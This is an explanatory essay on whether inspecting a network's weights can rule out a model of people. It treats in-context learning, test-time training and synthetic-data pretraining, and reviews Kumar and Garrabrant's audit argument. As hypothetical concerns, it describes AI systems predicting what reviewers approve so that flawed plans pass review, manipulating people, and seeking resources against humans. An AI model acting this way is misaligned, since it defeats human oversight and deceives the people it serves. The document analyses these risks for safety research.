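# What inspecting an AI's weights can and cannot guarantee about the models of people it builds later

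## Why inspect an AI for models of people, and what would a clean result mean?

In AI safety research, a human model is internal structure that lets an AI system predict people. Most large AI systems acquire one in training, because they learn from text, images and ratings that people produced. Some researchers have suggested building capable systems without one, since a system that cannot predict people would have trouble deceiving or manipulating them. Anyone who tries this has to check that the human model is absent, and the obvious way is to examine the trained network before using it.

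Suppose a laboratory trains a network only on physics data from simulators and instruments, with no human behaviour, language or preferences. Such human-free training excludes physics textbooks, because people wrote them. Inspectors examine the finished network and find no trace of human beings. A team of engineers then talks to the system every day for months. They pose problems in a formal notation, send back marked-up designs, attach test logs and sometimes explain what they had wanted. Nobody retrains the system. Does it have a model of the engineers by the end?

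No published experiment appears to have tested this case from start to finish, so the evidence must come from studies of its parts. The answer also depends on what the inspectors meant by "found no model of people."

### Weights, context and running state

A network's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. In the engineers' case they stay fixed, so the file on the last day is identical to the one the inspectors saw. Context is everything the system receives during use: the prompt, the conversation, tool results, and any notes it retrieves. Running state is what the system holds while working, including activations (the intermediate values the network computes from its input), cached computations that let it avoid reprocessing earlier material, and any memory it saves.

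When an engineer sends in a rejected drawing, the drawing is context, and the values the network computes from it are running state. If the system saves a note about the drawing, the note is part of its running state overnight and becomes context when the system retrieves it the next morning.

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using information in its context, with no change to its weights. It works roughly like a spreadsheet, where typing in new figures changes the totals but not the formulas.

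Weight-level inspection means examining a trained network before use to find out what it contains. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) lists what such work should deliver and puts access to the network's model of the world at the top. This means finding out what information in the network affects its output, including information the output never reveals. In the strict sense of inspection, inspectors have only the weights and never run the network. In the broad sense, they also run it on chosen test inputs and study the activations, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a specified property from those activations.

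Strict inspection is hard even on toy networks. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers, about 125,000 weights each, as plain text. The model could not run the networks. It did some real arithmetic, and worked out from one network's stored statistics that training had stopped after about three steps. But to identify what the networks classified, it relied on familiar datasets. It mistook classifiers of fast-food photos for classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos. When Ahmed scrambled one network's weights until it performed below chance, the model's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

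Most of these were single runs with one model, and Ahmed calls them exploratory. Ahmed also cites language models that other researchers fine-tuned to read weights, which reportedly reached up to 99% accuracy at simulating small transformers. Still, the failure is a problem for anyone looking for models of people, because a reader that fills gaps with what it expects might fill in "physics" when the file comes from a physics laboratory.

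An experiment by Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, shows the difference between the strict and the broad sense. They trained small networks on simulated patient records, planted a relationship in the data, and asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to find it. With the weights alone, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found a planted interaction between two laboratory values in only one run of three. With a tool for calculation, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did as well when the tool exposed only the network's predictions as when it exposed the weights, so the improvement came from being able to run the network.

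That result supports broad inspection, but it does not carry over easily to the engineers' case. Liu and Yang's networks take at most 20 numbers as input and hold no conversation, so an auditor can sample their behaviour fairly thoroughly. Nobody can test the physics system on every possible month of correspondence, and an inspector who runs it only on physics problems will see only the running state those problems produce.

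Interpreting even a single weight can depend on context. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) includes a weight that helps a network close quoted strings in program code. A quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best available description of when the weight mattered scored −0.98 for interpretability when it could refer only to the current token, the piece of text being processed. A description that could also refer to the previous eight tokens scored +0.83, well above the threshold for calling the weight interpretable. This example concerns punctuation, not people, but it shows that a weight's role may depend partly on earlier text.

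### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave reasons for wanting AI without human models. They observed that nearly all the practical work on safe general AI built human judgement into its basic setup, and they wanted more work on designs that don't need it. They did not claim that human models are always a mistake.

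Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about audits. They imagine a system that designs mass transit for a new city. Its makers test it in a sandbox on data for a fake city, then on stranger data, and each time it returns sensible-looking plans with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the makers should go ahead on the real city depends on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, a plan that looks good to the reviewers is decent evidence of a good plan. If it does, the plan may look good because the system can predict what reviewers approve of. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose rising score becomes a less and less reliable measure of how well they know the subject.

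Suppose half of a system's plans are good, and every good plan passes review. If one bad plan in ten also passes, a plan that passes is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Now suppose the system knows enough about its reviewers to get nine bad plans in ten past them. The probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. The plans are no worse on average and the reviewers are just as careful, but their approval now gives very little information about whether a plan is good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent.

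Some of the problem remains even if the system has no human model. Reviewers who reject a flawed plan will send the system back for debugging, and repeated debugging selects for versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts between versions, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval every time it runs.

They also worried about ordinary bugs. The first general AI may differ a little from its design, so systems close to that design should be safe too. If a system meant to do one bounded task ends up maximising something without limit, it seems better for it to maximise an abstract goal like puzzle solving than anything connected with human preferences. Their toy example is a flipped sign, which would turn a system for satisfying those preferences into one for frustrating them. Accurately encoded values also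 give outsiders something to threaten. A good psychological model also makes it easier to break into secure systems, hide activity and mislead people, because it reveals what mistakes people are likely to make and what they will overlook. They thought that a system that models people accurately is very close, in the space of possible designs, to one that manipulates them.

A model of a person might come to resemble a person, which raises two further concerns. The first is that a detailed enough model might itself be able to suffer, so a system that ran such models could mistreat them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this mind crime. The second is that a system that predicts people well might end up with unexpected agents, parts that pursue aims of their own. People pursue goals, and predicting a reasoner that picks actions for their consequences can turn into a search through possibilities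 that include such reasoners. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that human modelling made this only slightly more likely.

### What the case concedes

Kumar and Garrabrant's most important concession for inspection is that even abstract tasks reveal information about the people who set them. A transit system exists to serve passengers, so it is hard to state the task without describing them. Puzzles carry traces of their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant cite work by Rohin Shah and colleagues on what the state of the world implicitly reveals about human preferences.

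A physics curriculum has the same problem. If its simulated beams mostly carry loads of 50 to 100 kilograms at about 20 degrees, the data contain a little information about the humans who chose the examples. Training data can therefore be only more or less free of human traces, and an inspector who insists on finding none may be asking for something that no useful training set can provide.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede other difficulties. It is unclear how to get much good out of a system that models nobody. Proving theorems well, for example, does not by itself bring about a future that people would want. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things people care about, and the usual remedy is to have the machine infer what its users meant, which requires a model of the users. For some jobs, modelling people may be the best way to perform well.

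They conclude that designers should make this choice early, because a system should model humans either very well or not at all. The engineers' system fits this advice badly. If it starts with no human model and develops a rough one while working, it ends up between the two options without anyone having chosen that.

Garrabrant returned to the question in February 2021, in a recorded conversation with Shah, by then at DeepMind. His main reason had changed and now concerned inspection. He thought that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to tell a network that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a network models people for legitimate purposes or in order to manipulate them. If that is right, the only rule inspectors could hope to enforce is one against modelling people at all.

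Shah agreed that modelling people brings a system closer to manipulating them, but he replied that a ban on human models would give up human oversight of the system's reasoning, which he thought could add a great deal of safety. People can make an AI safer by watching how it reasons and giving feedback on the reasoning as well as the answers, but a system that learns from such feedback is likely to learn about the people who give it. Shah illustrated this with numbers he admitted were made up. Feedback on the reasoning might multiply the system's information about humans by ten on a physics task, but add only one per cent in sales or marketing, because those tasks already involve so much information about people.

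Much of the disagreement is about how well people can oversee a machine's reasoning. Shah was more optimistic about this, and the conversation doesn't settle it. He was also willing to believe that a science-only system somewhat smarter than people would be lower-risk. But a vastly smarter one, if it had goals, might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could do that quickly and then act against them. Garrabrant did not really dispute this, and said he would not want to rely on such systems forever. Neither had experimental evidence, but the same concern applies directly to the engineers, because a system with no human model at the start can acquire one later.

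### Habits, traits and beliefs

Human models vary in depth, and it helps to distinguish three levels. The shallowest captures statistical regularities in what people do, without explaining why. A system might predict that engineers ask for a safety margin of two, or that reviewers accept short reports more often than long ones. The second level captures an individual's traits, such as whether a particular engineer reads only the summary or distrusts any figure without an error bar. The deepest level represents a person's beliefs and aims.

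Suppose an engineer wrongly believes that a bracket has passed its load test. A model of her habits predicts that she will ask for the usual checks, and a model of her traits predicts that she will skim the report. A model of her beliefs predicts that she will skip the section on loads because she thinks the matter is settled, and that she will turn straight to it once somebody tells her the truth. Because the model of her beliefs is useful in new situations, it is the most valuable of the three, both for helping her and for deceiving her.

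The arguments for leaving people out of an AI's models depend on different levels of modeling. The transit audit can fail even if the AI models only people's habits. Kumar and Garrabrant give an accurate predictor of yes-or-no approval as one example of a human model. Their argument about manipulation requires a good psychological model, which suggests at least traits and probably beliefs. So inspectors who look for representations of belief and find none haven't addressed the transit problem. Conversely, an experiment in which a system picks up somebody's habits is no evidence that it could work out what they think.

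### What the inspectors might be claiming

When the inspectors report that the physics network is clean, they might mean that its weights don't already encode any facts or regularities about people. This is the most natural reading and the closest to what human-free training aims for.

They might instead mean that the network has no agent-modelling machinery, which is learned computation that infers the strategy, beliefs or aims of an agent, human or not. A network can have this machinery and know nothing about people. For example, one that learned a board game by playing against itself may be good at anticipating an opponent without ever having played a human. A listener to the 2021 conversation raised this possibility, and suggested that a system that understood agency might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant answered that thinking about agents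 in general was already scary, though less so than thinking about humans. He was also unsure whether a very powerful system could avoid it.

Or the inspectors might mean that the network has no general learning ability strong enough to produce either of these during use. General learning ability is the capacity to pick up many kinds of new regularities from context. A claim about this ability concerns what the network can become, whereas stored knowledge and existing machinery are things it has now.

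None of these claims implies the others. A network could store many facts about people and be unable to learn anything new from a conversation. The physics network, by contrast, is useful because it can find the pattern in an unfamiliar series of measurements, such as the resistance of a new alloy at forty temperatures, even if its weights encode no facts about people.

Over six weeks the engineers send back forty designs, each marked accepted or rejected. They accepted those with a plot on the first page and a safety margin above two, and rejected most of the others. The network processes the verdicts like any other series of measurements, and its forty-first design has a plot on the first page. The system has no concept of a person and does not need one to find this pattern, but its running state now contains a working predictor of the engineers' habits of approval. Kumar and Garrabrant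 described a pressure that acts between versions of a system, as reviewers reject and developers debug. Here that pressure acts within a single version while it works. If the inspectors examine the weights again, they will get the same clean result, because the weights have not changed.

Physics training could not have supplied the verdicts, because what this team accepts is contingent information, a fact about one particular world that somebody has to observe. Training can supply universal structure, meaning patterns that many sources of data share, such as an outcome that flips when a quantity crosses a threshold. The engineers provide the rest in the ordinary course of their work. It is much less certain that the system could go on to infer their traits from their habits, and then what they believe and want. It would need more evidence about each engineer, and either some agent-modelling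 machinery or enough learning ability to build the equivalent in its running state.

The example is invented, and a real network might not find the pattern in forty verdicts. But to rule out its finding the pattern, an inspector would have to show that the network cannot learn a simple rule from forty labelled cases, and such a network would probably do badly with the alloy too.

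## How can a network learn while its weights stay fixed?

After forty verdicts, the engineers' system could predict what they would accept, although its weights had not changed since the first day. This ability is called in-context learning. Researchers first noted it in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and they have debated ever since how a model with fixed weights can behave as if it were learning.

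### One pass through a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first turns each token of its input into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, whose main parts are an attention layer and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention layer brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. It multiplies each token's vector by fixed weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Then it compares the current token's query with the earlier tokens' keys and adds up their values, counting those with the best-matching keys most heavily. The MLP transforms the result. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

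The weights fix the rule for computing queries, keys and values, but the numbers that go into the rule come from the context. A stripped-down attention layer shows how much this allows. Suppose the context holds two solved cases, an input x₁ with its output y₁ and an input x₂ with its output y₂, and the task is to predict the output for a new input x. The layer uses the earlier inputs as keys, the earlier outputs as values and the new input as the query. It leaves out softmax, the step that ordinary attention uses to turn match scores into proportions, and its weights include a constant factor of 0.2:

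prediction = 0.2 × (y₁x₁x + y₂x₂x)

If the solved cases are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3, the layer predicts 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6. If they are (1, −1) and (2, −2), it predicts 0.2 × (−3 − 12) = −3. It has doubled the input in one case and changed its sign in the other. An inspector who opened the file would find the factor 0.2 and the wiring for some multiplications, but neither of these patterns. (The factor suits solved cases with inputs of 1 and 2 exactly. With others, a single layer like this would be less accurate.)

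Training can produce such a layer without anyone building it by hand. Suppose that every training sequence comes from a different source, and the network has to predict each item from the ones before it. Memorising one source's answers won't help much, because the next sequence comes from another, but working out from the early items what kind of source this is will help the network predict the later ones. Because training adjusts the weights to reduce error, it can leave behind a procedure for learning that runs whenever somebody uses the network.

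### Inference over possible tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that ordinary documents provide this kind of training. A short biography usually goes from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that recognises a biography early will predict the rest of it better. When a prompt stated that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then broke off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". On this account the model infers the hidden pattern that the examples share, which Xie and colleagues call a concept, and then continues the pattern. Its prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

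p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Suppose training has left the engineers' system with two hypotheses about the verdicts. Under the plot rule, a design passes if it has a plot on the first page and fails otherwise, but each verdict has a 10% chance of breaking the rule. Under the other hypothesis, verdicts are coin flips. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and nine of the first ten verdicts fit the plot rule. The plot rule gives those ten verdicts a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, and coin flipping gives them 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The probability of the plot rule therefore rises to about 98%. The network can make this update without changing any weights, because it only has to carry the running odds in its activations.

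Xie and colleagues proved a result of this kind for an idealised model. As examples accumulate, the influence of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially, provided the right concept is distinct enough from the rest. The proof assumes that the training data come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a visible symbol at each step, and that the model has learned this mixture perfectly. On a small synthetic dataset built to match this setting, both transformers and an older type of recurrent network learned in context, and they did better with more examples and with longer ones. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that these results are not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

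A further assumption is that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family of concepts that produced the training data. If that held for real systems, in-context learning would only select among patterns from training, and inspectors could in principle list those patterns and check that none involved people.

The evidence is mixed on whether models only select among tasks they learned in training. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones and saw no dramatic fall in performance. This suggests that the examples mostly helped the models recognise a task they had already learned. But Wei and colleagues later found that larger models start to learn from switched labels. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes work that separates recognising a familiar task from learning a mapping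 that was not available from training.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) produced both kinds of behaviour in small transformers. In one task, the network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. Some networks behaved as if they had memorised the training urns and were working out which one they faced. Others estimated the urn's mixture from the balls drawn so far, which also works for an urn that never appeared in training. A wider variety of training urns favoured the second strategy, although in some cases long training brought memorising back. A weighted average of the two strategies predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly.

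An inspector who listed the training urns would learn very little about what a generalising network might infer. Even strict selection would not keep the engineers out, because physics data could supply the general pattern behind the plot rule.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that large models do something close to this inference on unfamiliar sources. Balcells and colleagues gave six openly available language models long strings that used only two or three different letters, generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these processes themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state, given the letters so far. Balcells and colleagues fitted probes to the language models'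 activations to test whether the activations encoded these probabilities.

At each model's best layer, the probes accounted for between 83% and 99% of the variation in the ideal observer's probabilities. Probes fitted to shuffled or random probabilities did very badly. Balcells and colleagues then altered the part of the activations that the probes had picked out. The models predicted about as well as before when given the values appropriate to the string, but much worse when given unrelated values, so they were using this information.

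The experiment shows that a network with fixed weights can build and update a model of something it can't observe directly, using only the prompt. It doesn't bear on human-free training, because all six models were trained on human text. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, and the smallest model still did poorly on several of them. Accuracy levelled off only after 5,000 to 10,000 letters, which is far more than forty verdicts, though months of correspondence would easily exceed 10,000 letters. The letters came from random processes, not from people, but an engineer who is rushed some weeks and careful in others also has a hidden state that affects what she sends.

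Researchers disagree about how exact the inference is. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that, on small tasks where memorising is provably impossible, small transformers matched the correct probabilities to within about a thousandth of a bit. Large language models are less consistent. A coherent forecaster that gives the next design a 70% chance of acceptance should, on average, give the same figure for a design ten places later, since it has no new information yet. Falck and colleagues (2024) tested this requirement, known as the martingale property, on GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents in Social Science Research* (2025) reports that all three drifted, especially on longer sequences. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) measured the drift more directly, found it concentrated early on, and reduced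 it sharply with extra training. These failures count against the claim that language models are strict Bayesian reasoners, but they don't do much to reassure an inspector, because a system doesn't need perfectly coherent probabilities to notice that plots on the first page go with acceptance.

### An optimiser inside the forward pass

The inference account describes what a network computes but not how attention layers could do it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) hypothesized in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a trained transformer runs something like gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, within a single pass. Gradient descent is the standard way of training networks. It measures the error on some examples, makes the small change to the weights that would reduce that error fastest, and repeats.

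The stripped-down attention layer already does it. Take the function y = wx, start with w = 0, and measure the error on N solved cases as half the average squared difference between wxᵢ and yᵢ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes w by

Δw = (η/N) × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

For the cases (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.4, this gives Δw = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2. The new function is y = 2x, which predicts 6 for an input of 3. The attention layer computed the same sum, but it multiplied each term by the new input before adding rather than after, and it never stored w.

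Von Oswald and colleagues proved the general version of this for attention without softmax, then tested whether training would produce it. They generated a new random linear function for each training task, gave the network ten solved cases and trained it to predict the eleventh answer. After training, a one-layer network's predictions closely matched those of one gradient step, and its weights matched the ones in the proof apart from a difference of scale. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, apparently because they had also learned to correct for the curvature of the error. The match was still good but less close when the researchers restored softmax and the other parts of a standard transformer.

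These networks were trained only on random numbers, and their weights stored a method for fitting functions rather than any particular function. This is a small version of what worries the inspectors, although a linear function is much simpler than a model of a person. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and noted that it covered small transformers and simple regression.

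Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the result does not carry over to real language models, which learn from ordinary text rather than sequences of solved exercises. In a network the size of LLaMa-7B, the hand-built construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Gradient descent averages over a batch of examples, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMa-7B's output probabilities changed when it was given eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis."

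Even on linear regression, where the account is strongest, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a different algorithm, one that uses curvature as well as slope. Von Oswald and colleagues found a curvature correction in their own deeper networks, which is consistent with this claim.

The idea still describes some settings. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied prompts that list a model's earlier outputs with their scores, like the engineers' file of accepted and rejected designs. They proved that attention can combine such examples much as a reinforcement learning algorithm would, giving more influence to those with higher scores. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, but in tests on several language models, the outputs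 shifted towards the high-scoring examples and the attention weights were strongly correlated with the scores.

Few researchers now present inference and gradient descent as mutually exclusive explanations. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the single pass as an approximation to Bayesian prediction and calls the gradient-descent interpretation complementary. Other researchers look for the parts of the network responsible. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises work on induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it, and on other heads that carry a compact representation of the task. In larger models, the task-carrying heads seem to matter more. A large model probably uses several of these methods, depending on the prompt and its training, which would make inspection harder because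 there would be no single learning circuit to look for.

Proofs also show that a network with fixed weights can, in principle, compute different functions of its latest input, depending on the rest of the prompt. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), one fixed transformer can imitate any network in a certain restricted class if the prompt specifies that network's weights. *DeepThink* (2026) describes a similar result by Hu and colleagues, in which the prompt selects from a finite library of algorithms. The researchers chose the weights for these proofs, and no engineer would write such a prompt by accident.

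### Context as an equivalent change of weights

Dherin and colleagues instead asked what change to the weights would have had the same effect as the context. The answer takes a few lines of algebra and, unlike the other accounts, is exact.

Take one transformer block, and ignore for now the shortcut connections that let a vector bypass a layer. Let a be the attention output for the current token when the network sees that token alone, and let a′ be the output when the context comes first. The next layer multiplies what it receives by a weight matrix W, so with the context present it computes Wa′. The aim is to find a matrix D that produces the same result without the context:

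(W + D)a = Wa′

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves Da = W(a′ − a). Many matrices satisfy this equation, and one of them is

D = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying D by a gives W(a′ − a), as required, because aᵀa equals |a|² and cancels the denominator.

The theorem in *Learning without training* requires a to be nonzero, since the formula divides by its length. It also establishes that D is the unique solution to the equation with the smallest sum of squared entries, and that D doesn't change the layer's response to any vector at right angles to a. The same formula works when only part of the context is removed, but a is then the attention output that remains.

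For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1). The context changes the attention output by a′ − a = (0, 1), which W maps to (1, 3). Multiplying the column (1, 3) by the row (1, 0) and dividing by |a|² = 1 gives D, with rows (1, 0) and (3, 0). The patched matrix W + D therefore has rows (3, 1) and (3, 3).

- With the context and the original weights: Wa′ = (2 + 1, 0 + 3) = (3, 3).
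- Without the context and with patched weights: (W + D)a = (3, 3).

Suppose the next token gives b = (0, 1) on its own and b′ = (1, 1) with the same context. The correct result is Wb′ = (3, 3), but the old patch gives (W + D)b = (1, 3). The new token needs a different patch, with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). So D depends on the current input as well as the context, and one fixed patch can't in general reproduce the context's effect exactly throughout a conversation.

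The network never computes D either. It runs attention and then multiplies by the same W every time. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the hardware never performs the patched computation, though it would give an identical output.

Real transformers also have shortcut connections, which let the context affect the output by a route that avoids W. To account for this, Dherin and colleagues add a′ − a to a bias, a constant vector that the block adds at the end. They repeat the step for each block in turn. In a ten-layer transformer, the patched and unpatched computations agreed to about one part in a million. Many recent models have no such biases. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to these models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* by adjusting a scaling vector instead. They tested the method on Google's Gemma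 3 with a prompt asking for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt, recomputed the patches for every token, and got nearly the same scores for each next token. The method can become unstable when the computer stores numbers at low precision.

This identity doesn't explain learning, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training, when it can't learn anything useful. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the sequence of patches as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes could be written that way. Their evidence that the patches are related to learning comes from an experiment on linear regression, where the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from fine-tuning the network on the same examples.

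The identity shows that a context can have exactly the same effect as editing the weights. The formula for the edit contains W, so the weights limit which edits are possible, but it also contains a′, which depends on the context. The inspectors have W, but they can't calculate a′ because the engineers haven't written their messages yet.

### When the weights themselves change

An approximate version of the patch can be made permanent, which would store part of a conversation in the weights. Dherin and colleagues computed exact patches for up to 100 inputs that shared one context, then found the single matrix that fitted them best. In a one-layer network trained on regression, this fixed patch also worked fairly well on inputs outside that set.

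A growing number of systems routinely change weights during use, which is called test-time training. *Select-TTT* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a small part of the network consists of fast weights that serve as a memory. Each token supplies a key k and a value v, and the system takes one step of gradient descent so that the fast weights return something closer to v when given k. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) contrasts the fast weights with slow weights, which stay fixed during use and determine how the fast weights change.

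*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses an especially simple rule. The error is the negative of the overlap between Wk and v, so a gradient step with learning rate η adds ηvkᵀ to W, which, like D, is a column multiplied by a row. With η = 1, k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 3), the step adds the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), the same matrix as in the worked example. Unlike in that example, the system stores the change, so any later input that overlaps with (1, 0) will get a different result, even after the text that caused the change has dropped out of the context.

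Older methods changed far more of the weights. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes how Krause and colleagues updated every parameter of a language model as it read a test text. This cut the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, from 18.3 to 16.4. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing language models without retraining them from scratch, using the last matrix of each MLP block as the fast weights. An inspector would have examined these ordinary weights before use, but the system starts to overwrite them once it is working.

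The boundary between weights and running state here depends partly on how one describes the network. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* cites a proof that test-time training of the key-and-value kind is mathematically a form of attention without softmax, so an engineer could correctly call the changing matrix either weights or memory. How long the changes last matters more for inspection. Fast weights that belong to a single sequence are discarded when it ends, so the next session starts from the file that the inspectors approved.

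Other systems keep what they learn. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on changing weights during deployment. Some methods fine-tune a model on an objective built from the user's own query, and others turn its reasoning into small persistent memories. A third group gives the model a periodic "sleep" phase that moves experience from the context into its long-term parameters. If the physics system had such a phase, the engineers' verdicts could become part of its weights. A second inspection would then have something to find, but the first would describe weights the system no longer uses.

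## Can a learner trained without human data predict what people produce?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on random linear functions, and the networks could then fit a new linear function from examples in the context. But the new functions came from the same source as the training functions. The engineers' system would have to apply a method learned from physics to verdicts, notes and corrections, which come from people. No experiment seems to have tested this with a physics-trained network, but several groups have tried something similar. They trained networks on artificial data from random computations, then tested them on text, speech, music and tables of patient data.

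### Patterns from random programs

A string of random characters can't teach a network anything, because no part of it helps to predict any other part. If the characters first pass through a computer program, the output usually has some pattern, such as repetition or nesting. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses an old illustration in which a monkey hitting typewriter keys eventually types the works of Shakespeare, but a monkey at a computer produces them sooner, because it only has to type a program that prints them.

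Bloem expects some patterns to appear almost everywhere. For example, a character that is common at the start of a string will probably be common at the end too. The common character varies from string to string, so training favors checking the current string over remembering a particular character.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues had already trained networks this way in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated data with universal Turing machines, simple devices that can run any program. They wanted to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every possible program. Their networks could predict the output of algorithms outside the training data, but that output was still artificial.

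Bloem extended the test to text people had written. The training data came from small recurrent networks with random weights, which turned strings of random characters into partly predictable ones. Some of the output went through further random networks to give it deeper structure. Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million of these strings, then tested them, without further training, on predicting characters in Wikipedia articles, a German book from 1901, JavaScript code and Linux source code.

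The score in such tests is the number of bits a model needs per character, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct character. A model that gives the correct character a probability of one half needs one bit. There are 256 possible characters, so a model that gives them all equal probability needs 8 bits.

Bloem's transformers beat this chance level on every dataset. Bloem also compared them with a stronger baseline, a Markov model, which finds earlier places in the text where the last few characters occurred and counts what came next. The Markov model had the same context as the transformers, about 500 characters, and Bloem tuned how many characters it matched, from zero to five. The transformers did substantially better than the Markov model on the human-made data, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. Neither kind of model started with any information about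 English or German, so the transformers must have made better use of the same few lines of text.

The transformers did worse than the Markov model on most of the artificial datasets. They never solved one in which six random bits were followed by the same six in reverse order. Bloem concedes that calling the method universal is a slight overstatement.

Bloem also says that a model trained this way is guaranteed to contain no sensitive data and no social biases derived from data. The inspectors hope to say something close to this about the physics network. Bloem's claim seems right about stored knowledge, but it doesn't cover what the model picks up from the text it is reading.

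### Two networks that start from nothing

Most random programs print nothing of interest, so sampling them blindly wastes computing time. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the generator, to write better ones. Both the generator and the learner start with random weights. In each round, the generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a simulated machine runs them on random input. The learner then takes one training step on predicting the output bytes. The generator also takes a reinforcement learning step, which makes programs that earned a high reward more likely in future.

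The reward was the hard part. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner found difficult, but a program can be as difficult as it likes by printing random bytes. They settled on a measure of whether a sequence builds on what the learner has been able to learn. It compares two directions: the gradient, which shows how the new sequence would change the learner's weights, and the overall change in those weights since halfway through the training so far. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward is

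reward = | g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … |

where g is the gradient and d is the past change. Suppose a learner has two weights, and training has moved them by (2, 0). A sequence with gradient (3, 0) earns 6. A sequence with gradient (0, 3) earns nothing, because it pulls on a weight that hasn't been going anywhere, as random bytes tend to do. A sequence that the learner has already mastered also earns almost nothing, since its gradient is close to zero.

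Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that print Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these in 164 million randomly sampled programs.

They then tested the learner on web text, recorded speech, classical melodies, photographs, program code, formal mathematics and DNA. Neither network had trained on any natural data. On each dataset, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of computation C spent on self-play:

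L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

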